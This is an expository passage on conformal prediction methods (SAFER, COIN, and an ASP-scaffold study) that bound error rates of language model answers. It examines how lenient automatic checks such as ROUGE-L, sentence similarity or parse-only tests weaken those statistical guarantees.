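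The *SAFER* experiments used four checks: sentence similarity of at least 0.6, ROUGE-L of at least 0.3, two-way entailment, and the verdict of a small language model. Error rates stayed below the limit with all four. This is good evidence that the statistical method works with different checks, but it doesn't show that the checks are accurate, because the experiments used the same check to calibrate the system and to grade the results.

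The measured error rate also varied with the check. In one trivia setting with OpenChat-3.5, it was 4.8% under the language-model judge, 5.7% under ROUGE-L and 9.4% under entailment. All three rates were below the 52.5% limit, so they satisfied the guarantee. Some of the variation may come from differences in the answer sets, since each check also determined the thresholds. Calibrating with an automatic check and grading the test answers by hand would be more informative.

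Users often want one answer instead of a set. *COIN* therefore keeps or withholds a single answer depending on the model's uncertainty, and limits the error rate among the answers it keeps. For each uncertainty threshold, it counts the calibration answers whose uncertainty is below the threshold and how many of them are wrong. If 10 of 200 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5% and the 95% upper confidence limit is about 8%, so the threshold meets a 10% target but not a 5% one. *COIN* chooses the highest threshold that meets the target, to keep as many answers as possible.

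With the error limit set at 15%, this method kept 85% of one model's correct answers on a multiple-choice test, 36 percentage points more than an earlier method. The check on that test only compares letters, so the guarantee is about as reliable as the answer key. For trivia questions, the default check is a sentence-similarity score above 0.7. Hoche and colleagues' results suggest that sentence encoders can be far too lenient for this. Those results may not apply to short trivia answers, but if the check passed half of the wrong answers, a true error rate of 20% would look like 10%.

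The same approach could work for code, with a test suite as the check. A system would withhold programs the model is uncertain about and limit the share of the rest that fail the tests. The errors of weak test suites are mostly the dangerous kind, accepting programs that are wrong. The extended HumanEval tests suggested that 14% of GPT-4's passing programs were wrong. At that rate, if 10% of the released programs fail the tests, the true error rate is 10% + 0.14 × 90%, or about 23%. Generating more tests would bring the measured failure rate closer to the true error rate, provided that the expected outputs are right.

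### When the check is only that a program parses

*An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (Kaur, McPheat and colleagues, 2025) applied Quach and colleagues' method with an extremely lenient check. The task was to solve puzzles about the relative positions of objects. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters translated each puzzle into a program of facts and rules, and the solver clingo worked out the answer. The check returned 1 if clingo could parse the program and 0 otherwise.

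A program can parse and still be wrong. In one puzzle, U was above N and to the right, but the model wrote `top("U", "N")`, which leaves out "to the right". This code parses, so it passes the check, but it describes the wrong layout.

Kaur and colleagues calibrated the method on puzzles that take one to five steps of reasoning, then measured its accuracy. It was 80.0% for one-step puzzles, 70.5% for three steps and 65.0% for five. For 15-step puzzles, it was 0.5%. The method was still useful, since a single attempt by the same model solved only 45.0% of the one-step puzzles. But the guarantee covered only whether the method produced a program that parses, so it did not limit the number of wrong answers.

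The 15-step result is the most dramatic, but it is weaker evidence about the check. Those puzzles were much longer than any in the calibration set, so the guarantee would not have applied to them even with a perfect check. The shorter puzzles are a fairer test, and up to 35% of the answers to those were wrong.

Kaur and colleagues call syntactic correctness "an objective and reliable estimate of a sample's utility". It is objective, and unlike ROUGE-L it can't be satisfied by text that merely resembles a program. But the parser needs no reference answer, so a system can run it on every new program and determine with certainty whether the program parses. A statistical guarantee is more valuable for a property that the system can't check during use, such as whether the answer is right. The puzzles came with stored answers, so the calibration could have required clingo's answer to match the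 stored one. The guarantee would then have covered correct answers, although the method might have needed larger sets or failed to find thresholds that met the target.
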